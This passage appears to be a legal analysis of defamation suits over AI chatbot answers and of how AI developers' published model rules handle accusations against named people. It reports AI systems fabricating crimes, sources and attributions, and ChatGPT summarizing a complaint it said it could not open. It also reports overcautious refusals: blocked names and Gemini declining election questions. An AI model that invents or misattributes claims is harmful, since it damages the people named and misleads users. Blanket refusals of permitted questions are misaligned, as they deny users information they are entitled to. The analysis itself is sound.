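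Cason's second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent facts. A legal clinic at New York University had argued in a brief that this general knowledge should not be enough to prove negligence, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*. Cason agreed. She wrote that Walters's theory would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which amounts to strict liability. Walters needed evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would take, and he offered none.

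Walters also failed to show actual malice, which he had to prove as a public figure. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them, and Walters called no witness to contradict this. Goldman sees a problem with judging companies by industry practice, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets that practice and will nearly always meet it, while smaller companies may not.

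Third, Walters could not recover damages. He conceded in his deposition that he had suffered no actual damages. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, and he could not get presumed damages, which a court awards without proof of loss, partly because he had failed to show actual malice.

In 2023, Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here* quoted law professor Eugene Volokh as saying that such claims are viable in principle but that Walters's would be hard to maintain, because he apparently hadn't told OpenAI about the false statements. A letter to OpenAI would have kept his claim for punitive damages open. If ChatGPT had then repeated the accusation, the letter would also have given him some evidence that the company knew about the false statements.

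### Three suits that produced no ruling on the statements

In *Battle v. Microsoft*, a search engine running OpenAI's GPT-4 merged a professor with a convicted terrorist who had a similar name, according to NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You’re a Criminal. Can You Sue?* Every sentence in such an answer may come from an accurate page, so checking each one against its source would not catch the error. The assistant would also have to check that the pages were about the same person. The dispute went to arbitration, according to Lambert, so a private arbitrator will decide it and other courts may learn nothing from the result.

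Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, sued Google over a false claim in an AI overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that the sources Google cited did not support the claim and that Wolf River wants more than $100 million. The fair report privilege would probably have protected an accurate account of a real lawsuit, but it can't protect an account of a proceeding that never took place. The parties have so far argued mainly about where to hold the trial. Reason's *Large Libel Models* notes that Google moved the case to federal court and that a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026 because Google had missed a deadline.

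Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot said he had taken part in the attack on the U.S. Capitol on January 6, 2021. Starbuck says he was in Tennessee that day. Fortune reported that he asked for more than $5 million and that Meta responded that it had already released updates to improve its models. The two sides settled before a judge made any important rulings.

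### Starbuck v. Google: 22 statements after several complaints

Starbuck also sued Google, in October 2025. Unlike Walters, he had complained to the company before it made the statements he sued over, and he says a great many people read false statements about him.

Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court set out the plaintiff's allegations in her opinion of July 24, 2026. He alleged that in December 2023 he discovered that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if asked. He posted about this on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee wrote to him the same day. He posted again in February 2024, and two days later the employee told him that she had tried to help, had failed and had resigned. He later sent two letters, which reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

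The 22 statements at issue appeared between August 14 and October 17, 2025. According to the complaint, Google's AI generated claims that Starbuck's nanny had accused him of abuse, that he had lied about serving in the military, that a fictitious ex-wife had obtained a restraining order, and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck says the AI made up all of this and the sources it cited, and Google does not contend that any of it is true. Starbuck uses Bard's 2023 statements only as evidence that Google knew about the problem, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents the suit as being about them.

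Google accused Starbuck of deliberately misusing its tools to get these answers and said that his suit "fails to name a single person who was actually misled," Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters. Google asked Adams to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or harm.

She refused on all three, but this was a limited defeat for Google, because Delaware requires very little of a plaintiff at this stage. The judge must accept his allegations, draw reasonable inferences in his favor and ask only whether he could possibly win.

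That explains how Adams treated Starbuck's claim that other people had received the statements. He relied on Google's AI, which had supposedly stated in its output that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot that, according to the rest of his complaint, routinely lied about him. Adams thought it at least possible that the AI tracked its users, had counted correctly and had not been manipulated into giving the figure. The figure still seems close to worthless as evidence, because a system that can invent an ex-wife could also have invented the number. Google's own records would be a far better source.

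Starbuck had a stronger argument based on two people who, he says, asked him in 2025 about accusations they had received from Google's AI. He has not named them, and Adams did not yet require him to, although Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that both would eventually have to testify.

To show actual malice, Starbuck relied on a second "admission" from the AI, that Google had given it a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagree with politically. Adams called the theory sensational but did not rule out that an AI could examine its own design and report on it truthfully. She left the matter for discovery, when each side must hand over evidence to the other. Here again, engineers' emails and training records would be much better evidence than the chatbot's description of itself.

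The two letters matter more because a public figure suing a company must show that the particular people responsible for the publication knew it was false or seriously doubted it. Adams reasoned that the letters might have listed the same accusations that Starbuck later sued over, and might have reached people who could have stopped those accusations. Neither side had given her copies, so she did not know what the letters said. She also left open whether lawyers in a legal department count as people responsible for an AI's output. Nobody at Google decided to publish a sentence about Starbuck's nanny, whereas in *Sullivan* and the cases that followed it, a jury could examine the state of mind of a newspaper's editor or reporter.

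Harm was the easiest point. Starbuck said the statements made him fear an attack on himself or his family, and Adams held that such distress was enough even under Tennessee law, which does not let courts presume harm. She did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had conceded that it can for the purposes of its motion.

### Keene v. Google: a life sentence "according to Wikipedia"

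James Keene, an author and television producer, describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the Apple TV series *Black Bird* dramatized his story. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that in late May 2025, Google's AI overviews said he "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia." The overviews allegedly added later that the sentence was for murdering three women. Keene says in his complaint that the Wikipedia article did not mention a life sentence.

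The attribution "according to Wikipedia" was fabricated, and it probably made the claim more persuasive. A reader who distrusts AI may still trust an encyclopedia, and few people would open the article to check.

In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal district court in Northern Illinois let part of the case go ahead. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene must prove actual malice. Keene relies mainly on having complained to Google. He says he wrote to the company on May 27 and May 31, 2025, and again after June 27, and that it privately apologized for what it called an unknown error by its AI.

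Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, 2026, adding statements that he says appeared long after the apology. One, from June 2026, allegedly repeated that he was serving a life sentence. If he can prove that, Google will have trouble calling the original statement an isolated mistake. The other additions are weaker. In September an overview allegedly called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin," and another allegedly said that he got ten years in 1996 for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy." Keene says that he was no kingpin and was never charged with a weapons crime. But Reason reports that he went from prison to helping the FBI, so Google can argue that these statements are substantially true. Google had not responded to the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day.

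### Grybniak's suits: a real accusation, overstated

Sergii Grybniak's two suits, against Google and X, most closely resemble the situation of the governor and the clerk. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the U.S. financial regulator, had in fact charged him with selling crypto tokens without registering them and with misleading the buyers. A federal judge ruled against him on registration and refused his request for a ruling in his favor on fraud because the facts were in dispute. Grybniak then settled, accepting a $100,000 penalty and court orders restricting his conduct, without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations.

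Both companies' AI systems allegedly told users that a federal court had found Grybniak responsible for fraud or deception. The Volokh Conspiracy compares one of these answers, from Grok, with the record. Grok attributed the claim that Grybniak committed securities fraud to the SEC "and a federal court ruling." The SEC does seem to have made that claim, but it seems no federal court ruled that he committed securities fraud. Grybniak says the statements continued after he pointed out the error.

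An accurate answer would have been only one sentence longer: "The SEC accused Grybniak of securities fraud. A court found that he had sold unregistered securities but made no finding of fraud, and he settled without admitting any." ABC's anchor made the same kind of mistake about the Carroll verdict, and a court would probably examine Grok's answer the same way, by comparing it with what the judge decided.

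Google and X can argue that a reader who heard "fraud" was not completely misinformed, because the final judgment included orders under two parts of a statute that the SEC describes as an antifraud provision. Grybniak answers that those two parts cover mere negligence and don't require intent to deceive. His answer seems stronger, since the damage to his reputation comes from the idea that a judge found him dishonest. No ruling had been reported when Volokh wrote about the suits in June 2026.

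### No court has ruled on an accurate relay

The law firm BCLP's *AI and your business* lists four likely kinds of AI libel case: true facts about two people combined, invented claims, omissions that change the meaning, and misquotations. The suits so far fit that list only roughly, because Grybniak's suits concern a real accusation that the AI exaggerated. Sorting the suits by what the supposed source actually said is more useful here.

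| Type of error | Suits | What the source had said |
|---|---|---|
| Two people merged | Battle | The conviction was real but belonged to another man |
| Accusation or conduct invented | Walters, Wolf River, both Starbuck suits | Nothing of the kind, according to the plaintiffs |
| Claim credited to a page that did not make it | Keene | Nothing about a life sentence, according to Keene |
| Real accusation overstated | Grybniak (two suits) | The SEC alleged fraud, but the court did not find it |
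| Real accusation reported accurately | None | |

Many of the false statements were phrased as reports of other people's claims. According to the summaries in Adams's opinion, nine of the 22 statements about Starbuck said at least in part that someone had accused him of something. ChatGPT likewise told Riehl what a complaint alleged about Walters. Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have benefited from that wording. Google did not argue that reporting an accusation is safer than making one, and that argument would have been odd because the accusers did not exist.

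In each of these suits, the plaintiff can show the error by comparing the answer with its source, or by showing that there is no source. The clerk couldn't do either, because the governor did say on television that the clerk took bribes, and an assistant that reports this is reporting its source accurately. The clerk would have to rely on the republication rule.

No court has said whether that rule makes an AI company liable for an accurate report. The company would presumably invoke the privileges that protect the press, but none of these rulings addresses whether an AI company can use the fair report privilege or neutral reportage. No judge has had to decide whether a status note helps the company or counts against it. Grybniak's suits could raise some of these questions, because Google and X may well claim that they were reporting on an official proceeding. Even then, the judge could leave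 the questions undecided by holding that the report was inaccurate.

### How far a disclaimer protects the company

OpenAI's warnings persuaded Cason in *Walters* that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. They also counted as evidence that the company had been careful. Some were general, such as the instruction in OpenAI's terms of service, quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, not to treat the company's output as "a sole source of truth or factual information." AEI approves of the result because it gives AI companies a reason to be open about their products' faults.

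Google has also relied on disclaimers, so far without success. In *Keene* it argued that ordinary users would not believe that AI overviews convey facts, given the accompanying disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Durkin did not rule on that argument because the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. In *Starbuck*, Google asked Adams to accept the text of its disclaimers without formal evidence. She declined because she did not know what the disclaimers said at the time, how prominent they were, or whether people who asked about Starbuck had seen them. She also pointed out that Delaware law does not require that the reader believed the statement, so half of Cason's reasoning would not apply even if Google proved that everyone saw a warning.

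The Munich court went further and held Google responsible even though users could have checked its answer. None of the American judges has gone that far, but Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* that they should. He says a disclaimer can't work as a contract, because a user who accepts OpenAI's terms may give up some of their own rights but not Walters's. He compares the disclaimer to a newspaper reporting, "Our research reveals that John Smith is a child molester," and adding that this might be inaccurate. No court would excuse the newspaper, and a front-page warning of occasional mistakes would help even less. A label can protect a statement only if it shows that the statement isn't a factual claim, as with a parody. AI companies don't want to label their products as fiction, because they sell them as mostly reliable.

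Volokh's argument is persuasive as applied to general warnings such as "AI may make mistakes." Such a warning applies equally to every sentence an assistant writes, so it gives the user no reason to doubt one sentence more than another. If it were enough to prevent liability, every AI company would add it and, as Goldman remarks, this whole type of litigation would be moot.

In *Walters*, though, ChatGPT also gave a specific warning when it told Riehl that it could not open the document he wanted summarized. That is a good reason to distrust any summary that follows, and a reasonable reader would weigh it differently from a line of small print. But ChatGPT then supplied a summary anyway. An assistant that can't read a complaint should say so and not summarize it.

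A status note is even more specific. If other courts adopted Cason's approach, such a note could protect an assistant that relays the governor's charge, since a user who has just read that an inquiry found no evidence is unlikely to take the bribery as fact. Under Volokh's approach, the note might not help, because the republication rule he relies on applies even to a speaker who openly disbelieves the charge. Cason was a trial judge applying Georgia law to a user who knew the chatbot's claim was false, so a developer would be unwise to count on other courts following her.

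### Whether an AI answer is only a first draft

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* sets out what Volokh considers perhaps the strongest argument for protecting AI companies. The argument is that an AI answer can be a valuable first stab at a user's research, giving a tentative picture of a person or subject that the user can check and correct, and that society would lose something if fear of lawsuits made companies withhold such answers.

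Riehl used ChatGPT in this way. He found its summary suspicious and established the truth the same day without publishing anything. The two people who approached Starbuck also seem to have treated the AI's answer as something to check, since they asked him about it.

But they could ask him. A landlord who reads that an applicant has a criminal record will probably choose another tenant, and the applicant will never find out why. The argument also assumes that users will keep checking as AI improves. But according to a passage quoted by Reason, false answers can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users learn to trust it on subjects they know and then believe it on subjects they don't. A rule that depends on users' suspicion therefore gives the least protection when the false statement comes from the most reliable assistant.

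The case for the first draft is stronger when the answer shows the user where to look. A user who reads "The governor said this on March 3, and a state inquiry reported on it later" has two things to check, while one who reads "The clerk took bribes" has none.

### Liability after notice

Volokh's main proposal is that an AI company should become liable if someone notifies it of a specific false statement by its chatbot and it doesn't take reasonable steps to stop the statement. He published the proposal in a 2023 law review article and explains it in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. The proposal builds on the actual malice test. A company designing a chatbot doesn't know that it will accuse a particular man of a crime, but after the man writes to complain, somebody at the company knows that it has.

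His example is a person he calls R.R., about whom a chatbot invented a federal prosecution, along with supporting quotations it attributed to real publications. If R.R. reports this, someone at the company can search for the quotations and for a record of the prosecution, and find that neither exists. The company could then add the false assertion to a table. Software would compare each answer with the table before it goes out and remove anything that matches, without retraining the model.

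Volokh admits that such a filter would miss some versions of the claim, because models rarely phrase a claim the same way twice, and would also block some harmless sentences about R.R. He would require only reasonable steps, and he thinks a company that took them should not be liable for knowing falsehood. If a company says even this is too hard, he would make it prove that, and he is skeptical because its model can do well on a bar exam.

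Volokh cites *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a finding of actual malice against a newspaper whose staff had not listened to tapes that might have cleared the man they were writing about. He concludes that a publisher who receives a specific denial must look into it. He also compares AI companies to bookshops, which become liable once they learn that a particular book is libelous. He argues that AI companies deserve no more leniency than bookshops, because they made the system that wrote the words.

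Starbuck and Keene are in effect testing this theory. When Starbuck sued Google, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) noted that a court might find the company acted with actual malice if its executives and lawyers really knew about the false statements and let them continue. *Walters* does not rule this out, because Walters had not complained to OpenAI. Adams's ruling supports the theory somewhat, but only as something a plaintiff may try to prove.

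Volokh makes an exception for relayed claims. If an AI accurately passes on an allegation from a credible source and the accused person disputes it, he is "inclined to think" that the company should not have to investigate who is right. He is much stricter about quotations. If a quotation appears neither in the training data nor anywhere on the internet, he sees little reason to let a company keep producing it after a complaint. The difference makes sense because checking whether a governor said something takes minutes, while finding out whether it was true may take a state inquiry.

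The exception leaves a gap where the clerk needs help most. Suppose the clerk writes to an AI company and encloses the inquiry's report. The accusation is no longer an ordinary dispute between two people, and the governor may no longer look like a credible source. If the company puts "the clerk took bribes" in its table, a crude filter will also delete "The governor said that the clerk took bribes, but a state inquiry found no evidence," and voters will lose an accurate report about their governor. If the company does nothing, the assistant may keep repeating the charge without mentioning the inquiry. The company should block the bare assertion, keep the attributed report, and make sure that the inquiry's finding appears with it. Volokh's proposal would allow that, but he wrote it with inventions such as R.R.'s prosecution in mind, where there is nothing true to preserve.

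Notice also does little for people who never learn what an assistant is saying about them, or who learn only after losing a job. For private individuals, who need not prove actual malice, Volokh would add claims for negligent design. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* compares these to suits over defective products. A court would then ask whether a reasonable company would have built in a particular safeguard, such as a check that quotations match their sources. Cason's ruling shows that such a claim can fail if the plaintiff doesn't bring evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done, which probably means hiring an expert.

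John Goldberg, a tort expert at Harvard, found most of Volokh's article persuasive, including its conclusion that AI companies are substantially more exposed to defamation suits than older internet platforms. But he thought the companies' prospects for liability were "in some ways less grim" than Volokh supposes, according to Volokh in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*. The outcomes since then are consistent with both men's views. Courts have not treated AI companies as immune, but no American judge has ordered one to pay damages in the suits described here.

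Lidsky and Daves, in *Inevitable Errors*, argue that the law should leave "breathing space" for falsehoods that AI invents, as it does for honest human mistakes. In return, companies would have to warn users how common such errors are and keep records of searches for a limited time. The law would treat a company that did both as a distributor, like the bookshop, which brings their proposal close to Volokh's. They also think the law should treat a user who carelessly spreads an AI's falsehood like a journalist who relied on a bad source.

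The proposed record-keeping would let a court find out who received which statement and when. Starbuck had to rely instead on a chatbot's guess about how many people it had misinformed, and on two strangers he hasn't named. The records would also help the clerk by showing whether users read the governor's accusation with or without the inquiry's finding. But records of what people ask about each other are sensitive, so it would be important to keep them only briefly and allow access only by court order.

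## What developers tell their assistants to say, refuse or block

No court has ruled on whether an AI company may accurately report an accusation like the governor's, so what users read about the clerk depends largely on the companies' own rules. Some companies publish a description of how their models should behave and train the models to follow it. Some also publish the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Usage policies, by contrast, bind the customer. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid people to use its services for defamation, but that ban doesn't specify how ChatGPT should answer a voter who asks what the governor said.

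### OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first. System-level rules, which only OpenAI can change, come next, followed by instructions from developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) and then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone is enough to override them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

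The Spec has no section on defamation. It comes closest in a list of risks, where OpenAI gives "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of a mistake a model might make. An accurate report of the governor's interview isn't that kind of mistake. A system-level rule also requires the assistant to follow applicable law, including defamation law, but the rule gives little guidance while the law on accurately relaying false claims is unsettled.

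OpenAI's honesty rule tells the assistant not to mislead people, whether with untrue statements or by intentionally leaving out facts that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth." An assistant that has read the inquiry's report and answers only "The governor said that the clerk took bribes" breaks this rule, even though its sentence is true. An assistant that never looked for the inquiry doesn't break it, because it left nothing out intentionally. The *St. Amant* test has a similar gap, since it seldom penalizes a speaker who fails to investigate. OpenAI partly closes its own gap with a separate accuracy rule, under which an assistant that lacks confidence in an answer should look for more information, hedge or admit that it can't answer confidently.

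One of the Spec's worked examples, about business news, resembles the clerk's case. A user asks why one company wants to buy another. In the answer OpenAI approves, the assistant mentions reports that the buyer is interested and adds that neither company has confirmed them. OpenAI rejects an answer that presents the plan as fact and one that only calls the matter speculation. The approved answer attributes the claim and notes its status, though "there are reports" is a weak attribution. An assistant asked about the governor can be more specific by naming the speaker and the date.

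Another OpenAI example suggests that attribution may not be enough. A user asks for a sample of propaganda against an ethnic group and an explanation of why it is harmful. OpenAI approves an answer that identifies the quotation as propaganda and criticizes it, but rejects one that gives only the quotation and its historical origin. The example concerns hate speech, but if OpenAI applied the same standard to accusations against named people, an assistant would have to note the status of every claim it relayed.

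Users can also build the accusation into the question, as in "When did the governor reveal that the clerk took bribes?" OpenAI tells the assistant that the facts in its answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision of August 18, 2026 clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises." The bribery charge is unproven, so it counts as unsupported.

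A cautious model could still refuse under the privacy rule, which has root authority. The rule bars disclosing private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. For public figures, OpenAI allows information that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure." The governor's accusation is public, but repeating it could harm the clerk, and a literal reading of that phrase would rule out much political news. It makes more sense to treat an accusation broadcast on television as not private.

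OpenAI's other statements support that reading. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promised the freedom "to explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions." The Spec also tells the assistant never to avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial. But that instruction is only a guideline, so if a model wrongly classified the accusation as sensitive personal information, the hierarchy would require it to refuse.

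The result changes if the user pastes in a transcript of the interview. OpenAI wants the assistant to translate, summarize or reformat text the user supplies, even if it contains restricted or sensitive material, because the user already has it. The assistant may not add new disallowed material, and a link or a title doesn't count as supplying the text. A model that won't repeat the accusation from memory should therefore still summarize the transcript. This reasoning is weaker for harm to reputations than for most other risks, because the user may want to post the summary for people who haven't seen the transcript.

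OpenAI's guidance on commenting also depends on who receives the output. When a user asks for a change to a text in a chat, the assistant may point out problems in the text. If a developer's software will process the output and the developer has asked for only the result, the assistant should comply without comment. In OpenAI's example, the text is code with a bug, which the assistant should leave in place and mention only in a chat. By the same logic, a news app that requests "only a one-sentence summary" of the governor's interview could receive the accusation with no status note. The app's readers would then see the accusation alone, though they didn't ask for it in that form.

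The honesty rule doesn't prevent all fabricated attributions either. In another approved example, a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up official statistics, and the assistant supplies a false unemployment figure "according to the Ministry of Finance." OpenAI reasons that this isn't lying, because the user doesn't expect the truth. That reasoning doesn't address the risk of misleading third parties. If a satirist asks for a line in which the governor accuses the clerk of embezzlement, the satirist knows it is invented, but someone who later sees a screenshot may not.

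Developers can override OpenAI's honesty rule with an explicit instruction, because the rule has only user-level authority. In one example, a developer doesn't want customers to know which model its chatbot uses, and OpenAI approves of the chatbot answering that it isn't sure. OpenAI wants models to follow such instructions "without trying to police the truth" and relies on its usage policies to deal with developers who mislead people.

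Suppose the governor's supporters build a chatbot and tell it never to mention the inquiry. The honesty rule would not stop them. The rule on applicable law outranks a developer's instructions and might stop them, but only if leaving out the inquiry made the answer unlawful. OpenAI could also close the account, since the Spec says OpenAI's usage policies prohibit political campaigning. Users have more protection in ChatGPT, where OpenAI doesn't want outside customization to cause omissions that could make it harder for them to form informed opinions.

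### Anthropic's constitution and system prompts

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, published in January 2026. Its honesty standard applies to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it argues a side or plays a role at the user's request. "The governor said that the clerk took bribes" is a true, sincere assertion about the governor. But Anthropic also counts technically true statements and selective framing as deception when Claude uses them to create a false impression intentionally. As under OpenAI's rule, Claude may relay the accusation but may not knowingly hide the inquiry.

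Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives more concrete instructions. The prompt, dated September 1, doesn't mention defamation, but it allows Claude to discuss "virtually any topic factually and objectively," which covers the governor's interview.

Anthropic's prompt tells Claude to avoid "persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures," and to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures. So Claude should refuse to make up an accusation and attribute it to a governor in a campaign leaflet. The wording doesn't cover a made-up confession by a junior clerk, who isn't a public figure. A developer that wanted to protect the people least able to defend themselves publicly would extend the rule to all real people.

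Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid claims about any individual's mental state or motivation, and not to speculate about people's motives unless someone specifically asks. Anthropic wrote this instruction mainly with users' mental health in mind, but it is also relevant to the status note. "A state inquiry found no evidence" avoids such claims, unlike "The governor lied."

Anthropic also tells Claude to flag any name, figure or fact it can't verify, and to admit ignorance when it has no real basis for an answer. An assistant that obeyed this would not have invented a complaint against Mark Walters. For events after June 2026, when this model's reliable knowledge ends, Claude should neither confirm nor deny what it can't check and should suggest a web search. If the governor spoke in November and the search tool is off, Claude shouldn't confirm the user's account of the interview. "I have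 no information about that interview" would be safer for the clerk than "I can neither confirm nor deny that," because public officials who say the latter about a charge usually sound guilty.

The prompt works worst when a user asks for a persuasive essay arguing that the clerk took bribes. Anthropic treats a request to argue for a "political, ethical, policy, empirical, or other position" as a request for the best case its defenders would make. Claude should present it as their case, end with opposing views or factual disputes, and refuse it as harmful only if the position is very extreme, such as one that endangers children. This works well for an essay on tax policy, but for an alleged crime by a named person it would produce a page of accusations, with the inquiry mentioned at the end, where the user can easily delete it. Anthropic probably didn't have such essays in mind, but the prompt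 contains no exception for them.

Anthropic also has a copyright rule that tells Claude not to reproduce passages from articles, in whole or in part. Read strictly, it would force Claude to paraphrase the governor's words if it found them in a newspaper. An exact quotation would be more accurate, and in the United States it would give the company a better claim to immunity under Section 230. Presumably Anthropic didn't mean to stop Claude from quoting one sentence by a public official, and it could easily say so.

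According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these instructions apply to the Claude website and mobile apps, but not to the API, which other businesses use to build products on Claude. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) adds that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two products for longer tasks. A newspaper that builds a service for its readers on the API still gets a model trained on the constitution, but it must write its own rules on invented quotations and unverified facts.

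### Google, xAI and Meta

Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app come closer to banning false, harmful statements. They tell Gemini not to generate factual inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. Reputation isn't on that list, so a false bribery charge would count only if it led to one of those harms, such as the clerk losing a job. It is also unclear whether accurately reporting a false accusation would count as generating an inaccuracy.

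Elon Musk's company xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025. A version from that July told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated. Under that instruction, Grok could report that the governor made the accusation, because a recording substantiates it, but could not assert that the bribery happened. xAI deleted the instruction within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages.

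In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked internal Meta document that set standards for the company's chatbots. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It allowed the chatbots to write false content if they explicitly acknowledged that the content was untrue. One example was an article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection.

A chatbot's made-up article with a disclaimer resembles a report of a real accusation with a note on its accuracy, because both put a damaging claim next to a statement that undercuts it. But the governor's accusation exists whether or not an assistant reports it, and voters learn something from the report. The public learns nothing from an accusation the chatbot invented, and anyone can copy the article without the disclaimer.

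### Three ways to write the rule

A developer could ban all false, harmful statements, ban only the assistant's own false assertions, or let the model judge each case. The table shows how each approach would treat four possible answers.

| Answer | Ban on false, harmful statements | Ban on false assertions | Case-by-case judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The clerk took bribes." | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably refused |
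| "The governor said that the clerk took bribes. An inquiry found no evidence." | Forbidden if repeating a claim counts as stating it | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| "The governor said that the clerk took bribes." | Forbidden if repeating a claim counts as stating it | Allowed | Depends on the request |
| "The governor said that the clerk stole election funds," when the governor never said so | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably refused |

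The broad ban's main advantage is that software can help enforce it, for instance by blocking any answer that puts the clerk's name near the word "bribes." But such a filter would also block the clerk's denial and the inquiry's finding. A model could apply the ban more intelligently, but nobody may know yet whether an accusation is false. On the night of the interview, there was no inquiry to consult. If the developer treats unproven accusations as false, the assistant can't discuss a real scandal until somebody has proved it, which would mostly help powerful people with something to hide. If the developer allows them until someone refutes them, the ban doesn't protect the clerk during the weeks when most people are asking.

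A ban on false assertions avoids that problem, because the assistant only needs to know what the governor said. But it permits almost any smear that somebody else has already made. Without asserting anything false, an assistant could fill a page with accurately attributed insults from anonymous posts, or report the governor's charge and leave out the inquiry. The developer can fix much of this by requiring a named source and a note on the claim's status. Even then, the company could be liable under the republication rule.

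Case-by-case judgment lets the assistant consider details that a short rule would miss. It can leave out a junior clerk's name, or decline to give a landlord the governor's accusation as evidence about a tenant. But the same question may get different answers on different days, and a model could protect one party's officials more than the other's without anyone noticing. OpenAI gives a similar reason for including default rules in the Spec, arguing that working everything out from general principles on the fly is impractical and makes a model's behavior less predictable. An assistant that relies on judgment may also come to refuse more often, since the clerk might complain about an answer, while a voter who gets no answer will probably just look elsewhere.

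The ban on false assertions seems the best place to start. It fails mostly by leaving out context, which the developer can require the assistant to add. The broad ban fails by removing accurate information, which further instructions can't restore without weakening the ban.

### Blocking a person's name

Developers sometimes block a subject entirely instead of adjusting how the assistant words its answers. In its guidance on uncertainty, OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but below giving a correct answer with a hedge. By that ranking, declining to answer is reasonable when an assistant has no reliable information about the clerk, but a poor choice when it has access to the interview and the inquiry. A company may still prefer to block the subject after someone complains, because the complaint can make it easier to hold the company liable if the assistant repeats the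 falsehood.

Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, was in a position much like the clerk's. In 2023 he learned that ChatGPT was describing him as guilty in a bribery scandal at a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he had actually reported the bribery. His lawyers threatened to sue OpenAI. That spring ChatGPT also told Eugene Volokh that another law professor, Jonathan Turley, had been accused of sexually harassing a student on a trip to Alaska. It cited a *Washington Post* article that didn't exist.

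In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. The names included "David Mayer," which many people share, and Ars Technica found that Hood's and Turley's were also blocked. OpenAI lifted the block on Mayer's name within days, saying one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. The blocks on Hood and Turley stayed in place at the time.

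The filter that stopped ChatGPT from calling Hood a criminal also stopped it from saying that he had exposed the crime. Users couldn't ask about Turley's published legal commentary. Other people named Brian Hood or Jonathan Turley couldn't use their own names in ChatGPT, for example when they wanted help with a résumé. Ars Technica pointed out that someone could hide a blocked name in a web page to keep ChatGPT from processing the page.

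The error message didn't give a reason, so users could only guess why the name was blocked, and some suspected a conspiracy. The later edition of the Spec sets a better standard. If legal requirements beyond the Spec's own limits make the assistant omit something, OpenAI wants it to tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. A sentence such as "I can't discuss this person because of a legal complaint" would at least have prompted users to check another source. It would also have hinted at something discreditable about Hood, which is a drawback of any refusal that names a person.

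### Refusing questions about elections

Google's limits on election questions were much broader. In December 2023 the company announced that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot answered, and it extended the restrictions in 2024, when dozens of countries were voting. When people asked about candidates, Gemini replied that it was still learning how to answer and suggested Google Search. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Gemini was still refusing many political questions, and that in some tests it would not name the sitting U.S. president and vice president.

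Such a refusal is reasonable in some respects. A chatbot that gives the wrong polling date can cause someone to miss the vote, and a search engine can direct the user to the election office. Refusing to discuss any candidate also avoids favoring one of them. But if the governor is running for re-election, the refusal also applies to questions about the accusation against the clerk, when answers would be most useful to voters. The governor can keep repeating the accusation at rallies, and people who ask Gemini about it won't be told about the inquiry.

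A narrower limit would keep most of the benefit. Google could send users to election offices for dates and registration rules, which have official answers, and still let Gemini report what candidates have said. Gemini would need to attribute those claims reliably, which assistants don't always do.

### Withdrawing a model

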